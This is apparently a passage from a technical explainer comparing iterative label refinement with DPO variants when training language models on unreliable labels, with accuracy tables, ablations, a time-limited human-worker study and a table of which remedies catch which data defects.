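The judge needs to be only slightly better than chance for replacing answers to improve the dataset. Suppose the old and new answers are each right 35% of the time, independently. Exactly one of them is then right in 45.5% of cases. If the judge picks the right one in 60% of those cases, replacing every old answer that loses would repair 13.7% of the dataset and spoil 9.1%, a net gain of 4.6 percentage points.

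The table shows the larger model's accuracy over four rounds.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gains are modest, but ILR also beat DPO on database code, on safe instruction-following and with a 70-billion-parameter model. DPO had the help of a confidence filter, which kept only the 15% of comparisons the judge was surest of, because training on all of them had lowered first-round accuracy to 32%. Robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, as expected if a small model's errors come from faulty reasoning rather than random label flips.

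Two variants help explain why ILR works. When Ye and colleagues replaced examples without using the judge's comparisons, accuracy fell in all four settings, so even unreliable comparisons helped. When they trained with DPO using ILR's split halves or its old-against-new comparisons, results barely improved. Retraining from the original model lets a repaired example replace the old one, whereas DPO has to counteract what the model has already learned.

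They also ran two rounds with human workers under time limits. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later chose the model's correct explanation over that one. ILR again outperformed DPO, but this time DPO did improve the model before levelling off. The workers' comparisons were apparently fairly reliable even under time pressure, so this was a milder test than the simulations.

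### Which seed defects each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Responses on which sparse or noisy labels leave the score unsettled | Biases and accidental patterns that every model learns |
| Averaging policies across rounds | No particular defect, though it limits the damage from random flips | Consistent bias, and labels that are mostly wrong |
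| Uncertainty sampling | Pairs on which the estimator's verdict is unstable | Stable mistakes and consistent toss-ups |
| Confidence weighting | Close pairs, whose labels are most likely to be wrong | Confident errors learned from a biased seed |
| Filtered DPO | Preferred responses worse than the policy's own, including some flipped pairs | Poor responses that the policy cannot yet beat |
| Iterative label refinement | Bad example answers, when the judge is right more often than not | Errors that the judge shares |

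Averaging detects nothing by itself. Of the other remedies, only ILR used a judge that had not learned from the faulty data, so only ILR has a good chance of exposing a consistent bias in that data, provided the judge doesn't have the same bias.
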